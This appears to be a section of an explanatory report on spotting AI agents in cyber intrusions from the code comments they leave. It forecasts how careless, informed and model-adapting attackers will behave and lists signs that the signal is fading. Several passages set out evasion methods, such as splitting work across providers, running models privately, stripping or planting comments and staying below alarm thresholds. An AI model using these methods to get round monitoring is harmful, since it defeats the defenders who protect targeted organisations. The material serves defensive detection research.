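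Under the remaining proposals, AI systems would help sort alerts, companies that provide agents would report threats in a standard format, and an international exchange would combine reports from model providers, cloud companies and others. A provider may be able to read an attacker's requests to its model even if the attacker removes every comment before the code reaches the target. But an attacker can divide the work among several providers so that none of them sees the whole attack, or avoid providers by running a downloadable model privately.

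The argument for combining methods is partly mathematical. Suppose an attack takes ten steps and the defender has a 5% chance of detecting each one. If the chances are independent, the probability of detecting the attack at some point is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Doubling the chance at each step to 10% raises the total to about 65%, so even a weak signal can be useful. But this calculation works only if the steps are independent, and for comments alone they aren't, because an attacker who turns comments off will usually do so for all ten steps. A defender gains more by adding a different kind of evidence, such as canary tokens or rules against specific acts, than by looking harder for comments.

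Behavioural rules may also become less effective. Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that agents could keep each action below the alarm threshold and use the same tools as a company's own administrative agents.

### A forecast for three kinds of attacker

Careless attackers use a popular model in a standard harness and don't look closely at the code it sends. Their agents will probably keep leaving comments for as long as models write them by default. People who run attacking agents can be careless, as the DeepSeek operator that Unit 42 studied was when they exposed an entire home directory. The comments should remain useful for investigating these attacks afterwards, even if similar comments become too common in ordinary code to be useful for detecting attacks.

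Informed attackers use the same models but know that defenders read the comments, so they are likely to remove comments first, and any that remain may be planted. Less obvious habits should last longer, as writing style did in Pasquini and colleagues' false-name test. Defenders would also still have the timing of repairs and the hostile acts themselves as evidence.

Attackers who adapt their own models could train them to comment rarely or to imitate a particular programmer. No published study appears to have tested this against the detectors described in earlier sections. If it works, neither the presence nor the absence of comments will be useful evidence of who or what wrote the code. An attacker who runs the model privately also leaves no records with a provider, so defenders would have to rely on decoys and on detecting the actions the attack requires.

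If the developer of a popular attack tool made it remove comments automatically, it would do so even for careless attackers who didn't know that comments could reveal their use of AI. The signal could therefore fade suddenly across many attacks, rather than gradually as individual attackers learn to remove comments. Nobody has measured the signal repeatedly over time, so there isn't enough evidence to predict when it will fade.

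### What would show that the signal is fading

Several observations would be better evidence than another forecast.

| Observation | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Comments become rarer in intrusions that session logs or a model's developer confirm were run by agents | Attacking agents are leaving less text, whatever the reason |
| An attacker's comments vanish but its quick, specific repairs continue | An agent is still at work, and someone may be removing the text |
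| A widely used attack harness starts to suppress comments by default | Even careless attackers will soon leave less |
| New versions of a model comment less on a fixed set of tasks | The default habit is weakening |
| An unchanged detector wrongly flags more and more human-written code | Ordinary code is coming to resemble AI code |
| Attackers' logs include instructions to write misleading comments | The comments that remain are becoming less trustworthy |

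Researchers could collect some of this evidence without waiting for real attacks. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest running attacking agents in controlled exercises and recording the traces they leave. Repeating the same exercise with each new model and harness would show whether the comments are becoming rarer.

To measure how often agents still leave comments in real intrusions, investigators would have to select cases using other evidence. If they count only attacks they attributed to agents because of the comments, every case will contain them, and the signal will seem as strong as ever even if most agents have stopped leaving any text.
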